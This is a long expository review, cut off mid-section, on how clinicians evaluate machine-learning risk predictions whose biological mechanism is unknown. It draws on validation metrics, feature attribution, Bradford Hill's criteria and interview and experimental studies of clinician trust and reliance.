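# How clinicians judge machine-learning predictions that lack an established mechanism

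## What it means for a prediction to lack an established mechanism

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer an event such as a heart attack or death. Some models are short point scores that a doctor can add up by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which an algorithm searches large numbers of past records for patterns. Medical theory does not explain some of the patterns it finds.

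A prediction lacks an established mechanism when nobody can explain what chain of causes in the body links the model's inputs to the outcome it predicts. The clinician then has to decide whether the pattern behind the prediction is a discovery, an artefact of how a hospital collected its data or delivered its care, or a true regularity that would still mislead anyone who used it to choose a treatment.

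### From past records to a risk score

Developers fit a model to the records of patients whose outcomes they already know, adjusting the model's numbers until its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. They then keep those numbers fixed when they apply the model to new patients. Fitting requires no theory of the disease. If patients with an unusual laboratory value died more often, the model will usually give a higher risk to new patients who have it, whatever the reason for the deaths.

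Researchers judge a model's predictions by comparing them with what happened. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper uses data from 894 women and classes a woman as high risk if the model puts her probability of cancer at 10% or more.

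| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 414 of 578, or 72%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

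At the bedside, the positive predictive value matters most because the clinician knows the prediction but not yet the outcome. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Sensitivity and specificity do not change when only the ratio of people with the disease to people without it changes, because sensitivity uses only the first group and specificity only the second, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX data had cancer. If only 5% had, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 48 true positives and 339 false positives per 1,000 women, and the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 12%.

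A model can have a high AUC and still give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, though no woman would then reach the threshold for surgery. Calibration, the agreement between estimated and observed risk, is a separate property. ADNEX did less well on it, because 23% more women had cancer than its estimates implied.

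All of these figures make a model look better than it is if researchers compute them on the records used to build it, because the fitting procedure picks up coincidences along with real patterns. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly built models to predict death within 28 days from four genuine predictors and ten columns of noise. A model that used all the data had an AUC of 0.815, but in small samples the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Models therefore need external validation, which tests the finished model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between such tests, and they object to calling any model "validated" merely because someone has run one.

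None of these tests requires a mechanism. A model can do well on every one of them while nobody knows why it works.

### Two kinds of ignorance

When people call a medical model a black box, they may mean that nobody can follow its computation, or that nobody knows why the association it relies on holds in the body. These two problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

A model is opaque when people cannot follow its computation. The usual example is a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and may contain millions of weights. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, following the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, distinguishes opacity about how the training data produced the weights from opacity about why a given input leads to a given output. Clinicians treating patients mostly encounter the second kind.

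Ignorance about the body is closer to what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. Her term is somewhat broader than a missing mechanism, because further statistical studies can also reduce link uncertainty. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained the other, Deep Patient, on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but nobody could say what in the records foreshadowed the illness, or why.

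Deep Patient did surprisingly poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that having a test on record no longer distinguished one patient from another. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. Reading the model's weights would not have shown whether its success with schizophrenia had a similar source. That depends on facts about patients and hospitals, which can only be established with evidence from outside the model.

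*Clinical Outcomes, Incidence, Associated Factors, and Prediction Model of Intensive Care Unit* presents a four-item score for women who bleed heavily after a caesarean delivery. Estimated blood loss above 2,200 millilitres earns 3 points, general anaesthesia 1.5, and an emergency condition and a gestational age below 36.2 weeks 1 point each; a total above 2.5 predicts admission to intensive care. The score is easy to calculate, and its main item has a familiar mechanism, since severe blood loss deprives the organs of oxygen. Yet its positive predictive value was only 25.5%, despite a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 81.2%, so a familiar mechanism does not guarantee that most positive predictions will be correct.

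A transparent rule can use an unexplained predictor. For example, a COVID-19 checklist that gave a point for loss of smell would have been easy to follow. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) noted in *Turtles all the way down* that the biology of this symptom was still unclear at the time, although few people doubted that the infection caused it.

| | Mechanism established | Mechanism not established |
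|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the computation** | Point score for intensive care after heavy bleeding | Checklist that counts loss of smell toward COVID-19, as of 2021 |
| **People cannot follow the computation** | Neural network that classifies photographs of moles | Deep Patient's prediction of schizophrenia from medical records |

The bottom row is not clear-cut, because if nobody can follow how the melanoma network works, nobody can be quite certain that it responds to the mole rather than to something else in the photograph. Sullivan thinks that indirect tests, such as maps of the image regions that most affected the output, give enough assurance. That seems fair for photographs, where a dermatologist can recognise the highlighted region. It is harder to see what would give similar assurance for an opaque model that uses thousands of entries in a medical record.

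### What feature attribution can and cannot supply

The common remedy for opacity is feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. The most popular version, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the average risk in the population, adds the patient's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the size of each change depends on which features were added earlier, SHAP averages the changes over every possible order. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

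*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, against instructions. In the paper's invented population, 15% of people have diabetes, and the glucose reading equals 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the person has diabetes, plus random noise. The patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate, compared with an average of 60, and has a reading of 140. Given only the reading, the probability of diabetes rises from 15% to 61%. Given only the breakfast, it stays at 15%, because one meal has no bearing on who has diabetes. Given both, it falls to 2%, because the large breakfast is enough to explain the high reading.

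The Shapley value for carbohydrate is then the average of two steps:

½ × (15% − 15%) + ½ × (2% − 61%) ≈ −30 percentage points

The same calculation attributes about +17 points to the glucose reading, and the two contributions add up to the fall from 15% to 2%. This correctly explains the prediction, but it would be absurd as an explanation of the body, because it would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

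Readers can tell that breakfast's importance in this example is misleading because they already know how breakfast, glucose and diabetes are related. Martin and Haufe's correction, which reduces that importance to zero, needs a diagram of causes and effects as an input. For an unfamiliar association (one the clinician does not know from training, guidelines or the literature), there may be no such diagram, and a long red bar beside a laboratory value could reflect a cause, an artefact or a side effect of the other variables. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, likewise warns that a high SHAP value may point to an unmeasured proxy rather than a direct cause.

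Attributions help only partly, even with opacity. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that a doctor may want to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change the prediction. Attributions can show this only when the model behaves simply enough around that patient, and the display doesn't indicate whether it does.

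### Clinical plausibility

Clinicians also interpret ordinary test results alongside other evidence. If a laboratory reports a dangerously high potassium level in a patient who feels well, the doctor knows from pathophysiology, the study of how disease disturbs the body's workings, that potassium at this level can stop the heart. The doctor also knows from experience that blood cells sometimes burst in the tube and produce a false reading. Trials show which treatments work, guidelines set out what to do and how fast, and the patient's healthy appearance makes an urgent repeat test sensible. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) borrows the philosopher Paul Thagard's picture of a network in which statistical, mechanistic and experiential evidence support one another. Doctors cannot always make this network explicit. *Clinical applications of machine learning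 algorithms* (Watson, Krutzinna and colleagues, 2019) concedes that clinicians' inferences may rest more on experience and intuition than on explicit criteria. Doctors have also long used some treatments without knowing how they work.

When a prediction rests on an unfamiliar association, the clinician cannot appeal to pathophysiology, probably has no guideline to consult, and remembers no similar cases. The clinician can still judge clinical plausibility, meaning whether the prediction or the reasons displayed with it fit established medical knowledge and the patient's condition.

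How much weight a known mechanism deserves is an old question in the study of disease causes. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed plausibility among nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. He thought it helpful but would not demand it: "What is biologically plausible depends upon the biological knowledge of the day." He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger with typhus to blame the vermin on board, though lice do carry the disease. Hill also described about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, among whom 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with one death expected from national rates. Nobody had identified the agent responsible, but he doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

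Hill distinguished plausibility from coherence, which requires that a causal interpretation not seriously conflict with the known facts of the disease. A doctor who calls a prediction implausible may mean that no known mechanism explains it or that it contradicts known facts, which is a much stronger objection. Buis and van Roosmalen accept that a known mechanism makes a causal claim more probable, but warn that using plausibility as a test creates a bias against new associations, where statistical evidence could add the most.

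Hill wanted to know whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the disease occurs. This is harder to show than that a model predicts accurately, because a model can rank patients by risk correctly even if changing its inputs would do nothing for them. Hill's question matters when a clinician wants to use the prediction to choose a treatment.

### Trust, reliance and justified reliance

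Research on how clinicians respond to predictions measures several things that are easy to run together. Reported trust is what a clinician says about a model, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how far the clinician's decision moves toward the model's output. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way, whatever the questionnaire says. (Philosophers sometimes draw the line elsewhere and keep "trust" for relations between people that involve a knowing acceptance of risk.)

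Neither quantity shows whether the doctor was right to change their judgment. Reliance is justified when the doctor has good reason to think the model is accurate for similar patients and its output is relevant to the decision. Mattioli and Pelillo argue that trust, too, needs such grounds, and that a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model can produce misplaced confidence. The risk is greatest when an attribution display ranks familiar risk factors highest, because the doctor may feel reassured about a prediction that depends on something else.

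## What clinicians say about unfamiliar associations: interviews and surveys

Between October 2020 and December 2021, doctors and nurses at University Hospital Zurich helped developers design the display for a machine-learning model, and some of them saw predictors they could not explain. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) reports what they said. The work is several years old and covers one hospital and one model, but few studies have observed clinicians as they read an unfamiliar association on a screen.

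The patients had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Some such patients can develop delayed cerebral ischaemia in the following days, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply. The model estimated the chance of this happening within 48 hours. Half of the model used facts known at admission, such as age, diabetes and several established grades for the severity of the bleed. The other half used laboratory values that changed during the stay, including white blood cells and creatinine, a waste product measured to check the kidneys. The model averaged the estimates from the two halves to get the final risk. A chart of Shapley values showed how much each input raised (pink) or lowered (blue) the estimated risk.

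The research consisted of a survey of 95 clinicians, a focus group of three clinicians and three developers, and 11 interviews. The total of 112 participants is the sum of these, so it may count some people twice. Clinicians talked their way through the prototype in only seven of the interviews, and the remarks about particular laboratory values come from those seven.

One resident, a doctor still in specialist training, was content with the severity grades because their relationship to the complication is well established. The resident then noticed pink beside a high white blood cell count and asked, "can this be correct?" The resident knew of no such relationship and thought it might be "just a random correlation". An attending physician, a senior doctor who supervises others, found the system hard to trust because creatinine kept coming up without any evidence for it in the literature.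 The same physician also asked, "But what if the machine was indeed correct?" In that case, the physician said, they would have discovered a new biomarker and could learn a great deal from it.

The resident's suspicion was reasonable. The developers started from 60 candidate inputs and had records of 143 patients, about 69 of whom had the complication. With so few patients per candidate, some inputs will look useful by chance. But the laboratory half of the model had an AUC of 0.729, and the admission half, with its familiar grades, had 0.679. The error ranges overlap widely, so we can't conclude that the laboratory values predicted better, but there is no sign that they predicted worse. Each AUC is for a whole group of inputs, so we can't tell from it how well white blood cells or creatinine predicted individually.

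### New patterns or established knowledge

The developers in Zurich thought that the point of machine learning was to find "unknown patterns in the data". The clinicians wanted the system to rest on what clinical studies had already established, and said that they would not trust it otherwise. Bienefeld and colleagues describe this with a pair of terms from research on organisations: the developers wanted to explore new knowledge and the clinicians wanted to exploit old knowledge. The disagreement had practical consequences early on, when the group was choosing which biomarkers the model should include. (The developers' side of the contrast rests on four people, namely a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers.)

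The focus group suggests that clinicians respond this way because they have little time, rather than because they are closed-minded. An attending physician explained that when the risk score rises, staff must decide within minutes whether the result makes sense and whether to order an emergency scan, because these patients can deteriorate quickly. Doctors can use a known association immediately, but nobody can investigate an unknown one at the bedside. The physician who wondered about creatinine seems to have held both attitudes.

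Bienefeld and colleagues recommend designing for both exploration in research and the use of established knowledge in urgent decisions. This seems sensible, but it leaves open what the resident should do with a risk score that already incorporates the white blood cell count.

The developers had expected the Shapley values to help. One attending physician, who remarked on not being a mathematician, found the chart for the changing laboratory values useless. The physician wanted to know instead what the team did on the day when the risk was high, whether the patient went on to develop the complication, and whether giving mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk. The answers to the first two questions are in the patient's record. The third is about cause and effect, and the model cannot be used to answer it because its developers fitted it only to correlations.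 Bienefeld and colleagues warn that a tool for trying out different inputs could mislead users, because someone who entered a lower creatinine would see the score fall and might conclude that treating the kidneys would protect the brain.

When the results looked clinically plausible, the Zurich clinicians could trust them without understanding how the model had reached them. The developers had expected that trust to come from explanations.

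In a more recent set of interviews, clinicians welcomed a familiar explanation. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals a prototype that predicts when a patient with heart failure is about to deteriorate. Ten said that the feature attribution agreed with their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist said of the largest contributor, NT-proBNP, a hormone fragment that a strained heart releases: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Twelve preferred the feature attribution display to the two alternatives. However, two cardiologists with more than 40 years of experience each had already reviewed the patient case and the explanations for plausibility, so the participants had little chance of meeting an association that they would doubt.

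Clinicians can also find an explanation too familiar. One of the alternatives in the German interviews was a short rule stating which laboratory values were enough to produce the prediction. Ten participants criticised its relevance, a category that included complaints that the information was self-evident. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians about AI in general, and simplicity bothered some of them. They liked feature attributions for being quick to read, but one thought such a tidy bar chart was almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Clinicians seem to want reasons that they recognise but that also tell them something new, and an unfamiliar association gives them only something new.

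### Why one unfamiliar factor taught and others did not

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports reactions of both kinds. The study tested AICare, which estimates the risk of death within a year for patients with kidney failure and the risk of preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby. AICare showed a curve of the patient's risk over successive visits, a list of factors ranked by importance, and a short text that a large language model had written from the results. Sixteen clinicians in three Chinese hospital departments each judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. Nine of the 16 then gave interviews.

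One attending physician in a kidney department said that she usually focused on indicators such as albumin and potassium. AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium in the blood, and she said this "opened up my thinking". She said such a discrepancy would lead her to consult the literature and question diagnostic habits that she called "fixed and limited".

By contrast, a chief physician at another hospital said she distrusted the system when it gave priority to cystatin C, a protein doctors use to gauge kidney function, in a context where this contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse thought the model might be giving uric acid too much weight across different kinds of patient.

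Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to clinical plausibility. They argue that clinicians learn from disagreement only when the system's rationale is clinically plausible, and otherwise dismiss a new insight as an artefact of the algorithm. The examples fit this explanation, but they could hardly have failed to, because nobody rated the plausibility of the factors beforehand. The researchers learned that cystatin C was implausible from the person who rejected it.

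Austin Bradford Hill's distinction between plausibility and coherence makes the answer more precise. Sodium and parathyroid hormone were not part of the attending physician's routine, but she gave no reason to reject them. Cystatin C conflicted with something the chief physician believed she knew. On this reading, clinicians are much more tolerant of findings they can't explain than of findings that contradict what they know. The uric acid case fits less well, because the nurse objected to how much weight uric acid received but did not deny that it mattered.

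How closely a factor seems related to the disease may also matter. Kidney specialists deal with sodium and parathyroid hormone all the time, and can easily connect either with how a patient with kidney failure will fare. The intensive care doctors in Zurich also knew creatinine as a measurement, but they couldn't see how the kidneys would be linked to a loss of blood supply in the brain. Clinicians may therefore find an association unfamiliar even when they know every term in it, and be more willing to consider it if they can easily imagine a mechanism. This is a conjecture from a handful of remarks, and an easily imagined mechanism would not make an association more likely to be true.

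The clinicians' reactions may have differed for more ordinary reasons. They were different people looking at different patients, and no two of them commented on the same factor. The attending physician also committed only to some reading about parathyroid hormone, and did not say that she would treat any patient differently because of it.

Some of the output the clinicians rejected was wrong. In one case, the generated text listed "digestive system disease" as a concern although the patient's record contained a zero for it. A chief physician commented, "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it." She was right about that error, which anyone could confirm by checking the record, but a patient's record could not settle whether cystatin C deserved its rank.

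The clinicians' trust in AICare averaged 5.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant change (p = 0.018). If AICare had no effect on confidence, a difference at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.619).

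The accuracy figures come from only eight staff in one kidney department. Each person assessed five cases without AICare and five with it, which works out to 25 correct assessments out of 40 without it and 29 out of 40 with it. That difference is compatible with a worthwhile improvement or none, so the study doesn't show that AICare left accuracy unchanged. The clinicians became more confident with AICare, but there is no good evidence that they became more accurate. Controlled experiments can test this better than a study of this size.

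### When the model contradicts the clinician

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports what radiologists said they would do if they disagreed with a model's conclusion, whereas the clinicians in Zurich and China mostly commented on a model's reasons. The 46 respondents, 26 radiologists and 20 residents, worked in different hospitals in one metropolitan area. Most would look for more information before accepting or rejecting the model's diagnosis. Sixteen of the residents would study the model's explanations, as would ten of the about 14 senior radiologists, who had more than ten years of experience. Many of the senior radiologists, unlike the residents, would also ask colleagues or turn to the literature. Only three respondents said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all.

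Some of these habits are more useful than others when an association is unfamiliar. The explanation for an image is often a heat map of the regions that influenced the output, which can show that the model responded to something outside the organ in question. If the map highlights a feature inside the organ that radiologists do not normally consider, studying it for longer will not show whether the feature matters, though colleagues and published research might. But if the association is new, there will be no published research on it, and that absence is what made the Zurich physician doubt creatinine.

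Forty-two of the 46 radiologists called explainability a necessary condition for trust, yet most of them also said that a model without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. They may be willing to use a tool they do not fully trust, or survey respondents may tend to endorse each desirable feature they are asked about. Most also wanted external validation (78%) and tests on new patients as they arrive (74%).

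When asked where machine learning could help most, the respondents tended to choose managing workflow, taking over routine and tedious diagnostic tasks, and flagging urgent findings. Very few chose help with rare or difficult diagnoses. A radiologist who wants relief from routine work has not asked for new patterns that go beyond established knowledge, and may regard them as a nuisance.

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mixture of openness and caution among intensive care staff in Bristol. One doctor said an alert might point to a problem the doctor had missed, but would not be enough to act on. Another said the team would note a suggestion that did not match the patient's clinical state and "respectfully ignore it", as they do all the time. The sample was only seven people, none of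 them consultants, the most senior grade of hospital doctor in Britain.

Clinicians are this cautious partly because they have information that the model lacks. The Bristol staff talked about standing at the end of the bed and looking at the patient. In Zurich, an attending physician pointed out that the system could not see, hear or touch anyone, and would miss an arm that the patient could no longer move. Such information is a good reason, unrelated to mechanism, to overrule a prediction for a particular patient, but it gives little reason to doubt the association itself. A patient with a high white blood cell count may look well and remain well even if the count does predict the complication in patients generally.

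### Explanations first, track record later

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, which came close to testing whether clinicians reject a good prediction because its explanation is strange. The participants saw scenarios from a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct warning. The leading factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the factors from the other did.

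This did not trouble the participants much. Six of the 14 valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said that staff would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", and that it was then their job to find out what was going on with the patient. This makes sense for an alert that mainly serves to bring someone to the bedside, because the examination that follows does not depend on the model's explanation.

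However, 12 participants said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own way of thinking, and one senior doctor preferred one of the two explanations because it fitted "my ground truth". Four thought a plausible explanation could also challenge a clinician's view. As in the AICare interviews, the explanation had to be plausible before it could change anyone's mind.

Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians first meet a tool and matter less as they get used to it. Eleven participants said their trust would depend on repeated use, consistent performance and seeing how patients fared. The conclusion is believable, but the study didn't follow clinicians' trust over time. Interviewers spoke to each participant once, in 2024, about a desktop prototype, and none of the decision-support systems participants used at work relied on AI. The conclusion combines the clinicians'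 predictions about their own attitudes with an existing theory of how trust develops.

The scenarios also contained only correct predictions, which probably made participants more accepting of odd explanations than they would be on a ward. There, clinicians don't yet know whether a warning is right, and an odd explanation is one of the few signs that it may be wrong.

If Rahman is right about familiarity, clinicians who have seen a tool succeed many times would pay less attention to the factors behind its predictions and be less likely to notice an unfamiliar one. They might come to accept an unfamiliar association without anyone having investigated it. Personal experience is also a rough guide to a warning system's accuracy, because when a patient stays well after an alert, the alert may have been false or the treatment that followed may have worked.

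Some clinicians would accept formal testing in place of personal experience. Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed the matter with Röber and colleagues said that trust comes automatically once a device has passed its tests and gained approval, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing exactly how it works. The comparison works well for opaque devices but less well for predictions without a known mechanism. A doctor who doesn't know how a potassium analyser works still knows what potassium does to the heart, but lacks that kind of knowledge about an unfamiliar association.

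Another of the Dutch clinicians separated trust from responsibility. A doctor may trust a device and still have to answer for the decision, and this clinician wondered how anyone could feel comfortable with that when the decision was "not your own thought". A certificate would not remove this worry, though a reason the doctor could repeat to the patient might.

Clinicians hardly mentioned mechanism in interviews about ALERT, a model that predicts death within six months for people with advanced cancer. For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses and social workers in New York. One oncologist wanted to see "data on its actual accuracy" before changing any decisions. Others asked how the model would keep up with new treatments and warned against relying on it too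 heavily. None of the seven themes the researchers identified concerns the biological link between the model's inputs and death.

There are two likely reasons. First, the hospital meant to use the prediction to prompt earlier conversations about what patients wanted from their care, which can be worth having whatever is driving the risk. Second, interviewers asked when clinicians would want the prediction and whether they would share it with families, so no one was shown a strange laboratory value they might object to. In Zurich, by contrast, the screen listed the factors behind the prediction, and the doctors were thinking about scans and drugs. Clinicians may ask for a mechanism mainly when they can see the model's inputs and when the next step is treatment.

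### Juniors and seniors

Several of these studies report that experience changes how clinicians deal with a model. Participants in Rahman's interviews usually said that junior staff need explanations more, because they are still learning to reason clinically, while senior staff use them to confirm what they already think. But only three of the 14 participants had less than ten years of experience, and the quotations illustrating this view come from senior nurses and doctors, so the finding partly reflects what senior staff believe about juniors.

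In the AICare study, Zhu and colleagues analysed screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current state. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the model's logic and novices using the display to structure their thinking. The seniors' extra checking did not go with lower trust. Across all 16 participants, seniors rated their trust in AICare at 5.37 out of 7 on average, and juniors at 4.94.

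In the department where the researchers measured accuracy, seniors got 14 of 25 assessments right without AICare and 20 of 25 with it, while juniors got 11 of 15 right without it and 9 of 15 with it. Neither change was significant, and there were only three juniors, so the data are far too limited to conclude that the system helped those who checked it and misled those who did not. It is also unclear who the juniors were, since the paper defines them as having five years of experience or less but lists only one such person among the eight in that department.

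In the radiology survey, 86% of the senior radiologists named bias in the data or training as a major concern, compared with 45% of the residents. This matters for unfamiliar associations because biased data often produce artefacts. Only half of the seniors thought an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias. Their caution seems sound, because a feature attribution shows little about where a pattern came from. The Dutch interviewees worried that the next generation of doctors may be less critical because they will develop their expertise with these systems already in use.

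Among the 95 clinicians in the Zurich survey, years of experience had almost no correlation with the intention to use the system (0.04), so senior clinicians do not seem more hostile to machine learning. Individual reactions did not follow rank either. In Zurich, the resident suspected a chance correlation while the attending physician imagined a discovery. In China, the mid-career doctor was intrigued and the chief physician was not. Seniority may affect how clinicians check an unfamiliar association more than whether they accept it.

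### Stated reasons and actual decisions

All of this assumes that clinicians can say what would persuade them, and the Zurich survey gives some reason to doubt that. Before anyone had used the prototype, the clinicians' intention to use the system averaged 6.37 out of 7. They objected later, when they were considering a particular patient and a particular laboratory value. Agreeing in general to use a model is easy, and it was a poor guide to how clinicians would react to creatinine.

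Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, came closer to observing influence directly. They showed 39 American nurses and physicians five hospital patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the participants listed the five features they considered the most important signs of high risk. They then saw three types of explanation, one at a time, and could revise the list after each.

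Each explanation changed 0.68 rankings on average, so all three together changed about two per patient. Feature attributions had the largest effect, at 0.81. Explanations can therefore modestly shift what clinicians regard as important, at least in a ranking exercise. Participants themselves rated this influence at 0.34 on average, on a scale from −2 to +2. Brown and colleagues caution that such self-reports may not agree with objective measures. They did not assess whether the revised lists were better than the original ones, so a change could mean that a clinician had learned something or had been misled.

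The interview samples range from seven to 19 people, and researchers recruited most participants through professional contacts, referrals or word of mouth. Röber and colleagues suspect that people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to agree to talk. Small samples are adequate for learning which reasons clinicians give, but a figure such as three out of eight is very weak evidence of how common a reason is among doctors in general.

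The most serious gap is that none of the researchers checked whether the doubted associations were real. For the white blood cell count in Zurich, this would have meant testing whether it still predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia in another hospital's patients after adjusting for the severity of the bleed. It would also have meant looking for other explanations for a high count, such as infection or steroid treatment. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the count would have shown how much it contributed. Without such results, either the resident who suspected a random correlation or the physician who wondered about a new biomarker could be right.

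## What clinicians do in controlled experiments

In an experiment, researchers can choose patients whose diagnosis they already know and decide what advice a clinician sees. They can then score the clinician's response as right or wrong, which nobody could do with the interview remarks about creatinine or cystatin C. Two errors matter for unfamiliar associations: false acceptance, which is acting on an association that is spurious or that misleads for the decision at hand, and false rejection, which is dismissing a genuine one that would have helped patients.

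Most experiments test whether clinicians follow advice that is wrong for a particular patient. This is slightly different from testing whether they can tell a genuine association from a spurious one, because predictions based on a genuine association are wrong for some patients and those based on a spurious one are sometimes right by luck. These experiments are still the best available evidence of what clinicians do when a model contradicts them.

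### Doctors and wrong advice about skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 people without medical training. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. The model was wrong about two. The doctors had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, and the model was wrong about 2.5 of these on average. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to see nothing more, or to also see a heat map, similar photographs, or a written explanation from a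 large language model. They also randomised whether people gave their own answer before or after seeing the model's.

The laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the model's help, but they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. With written explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 points when the model was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. In one case the model misclassified an odd-looking but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a real criterion for melanoma, in support of the wrong diagnosis.

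Without the model, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and its predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, so Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors are resilient to the model's errors. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author, who says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against it, so they catch bad explanations.

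The accuracy figures don't support a conclusion this strong. The doctors were right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the cases the model got wrong, following it every time could have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the model has accepted bad advice, but the doctor's accuracy stays the same. Counting how often doctors adopted the model's wrong answers would have been more informative.

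Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, so both groups faced equally difficult cases. The students were more often "deferential" than the doctors, meaning they were correct only on cases where the model was right. But this definition also includes people who are just bad at the task. A student who ignored the model and missed the two or three cases it got wrong would count as deferential. It is therefore unsurprising that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw the model (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others).

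Seeing the model's answer first also increased the share of doctors who were deferential, by 19 percentage points among those who received written explanations. Differences in skill are less likely to explain this, because the researchers assigned the order at random. But the estimate is imprecise, because the 153 doctors were split among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

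If clinicians do check predictions against their training, as the lead author suggests, they will catch many bad explanations but also tend to reject good ones that their training doesn't cover. The experiment could not test whether they reject such explanations, because the written explanations were based on signs that doctors already use to diagnose skin disease.

### Explanations that put some clinicians off

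In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured reliance more directly. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here the participants had to judge by eye. They assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of images from fetuses of known age.

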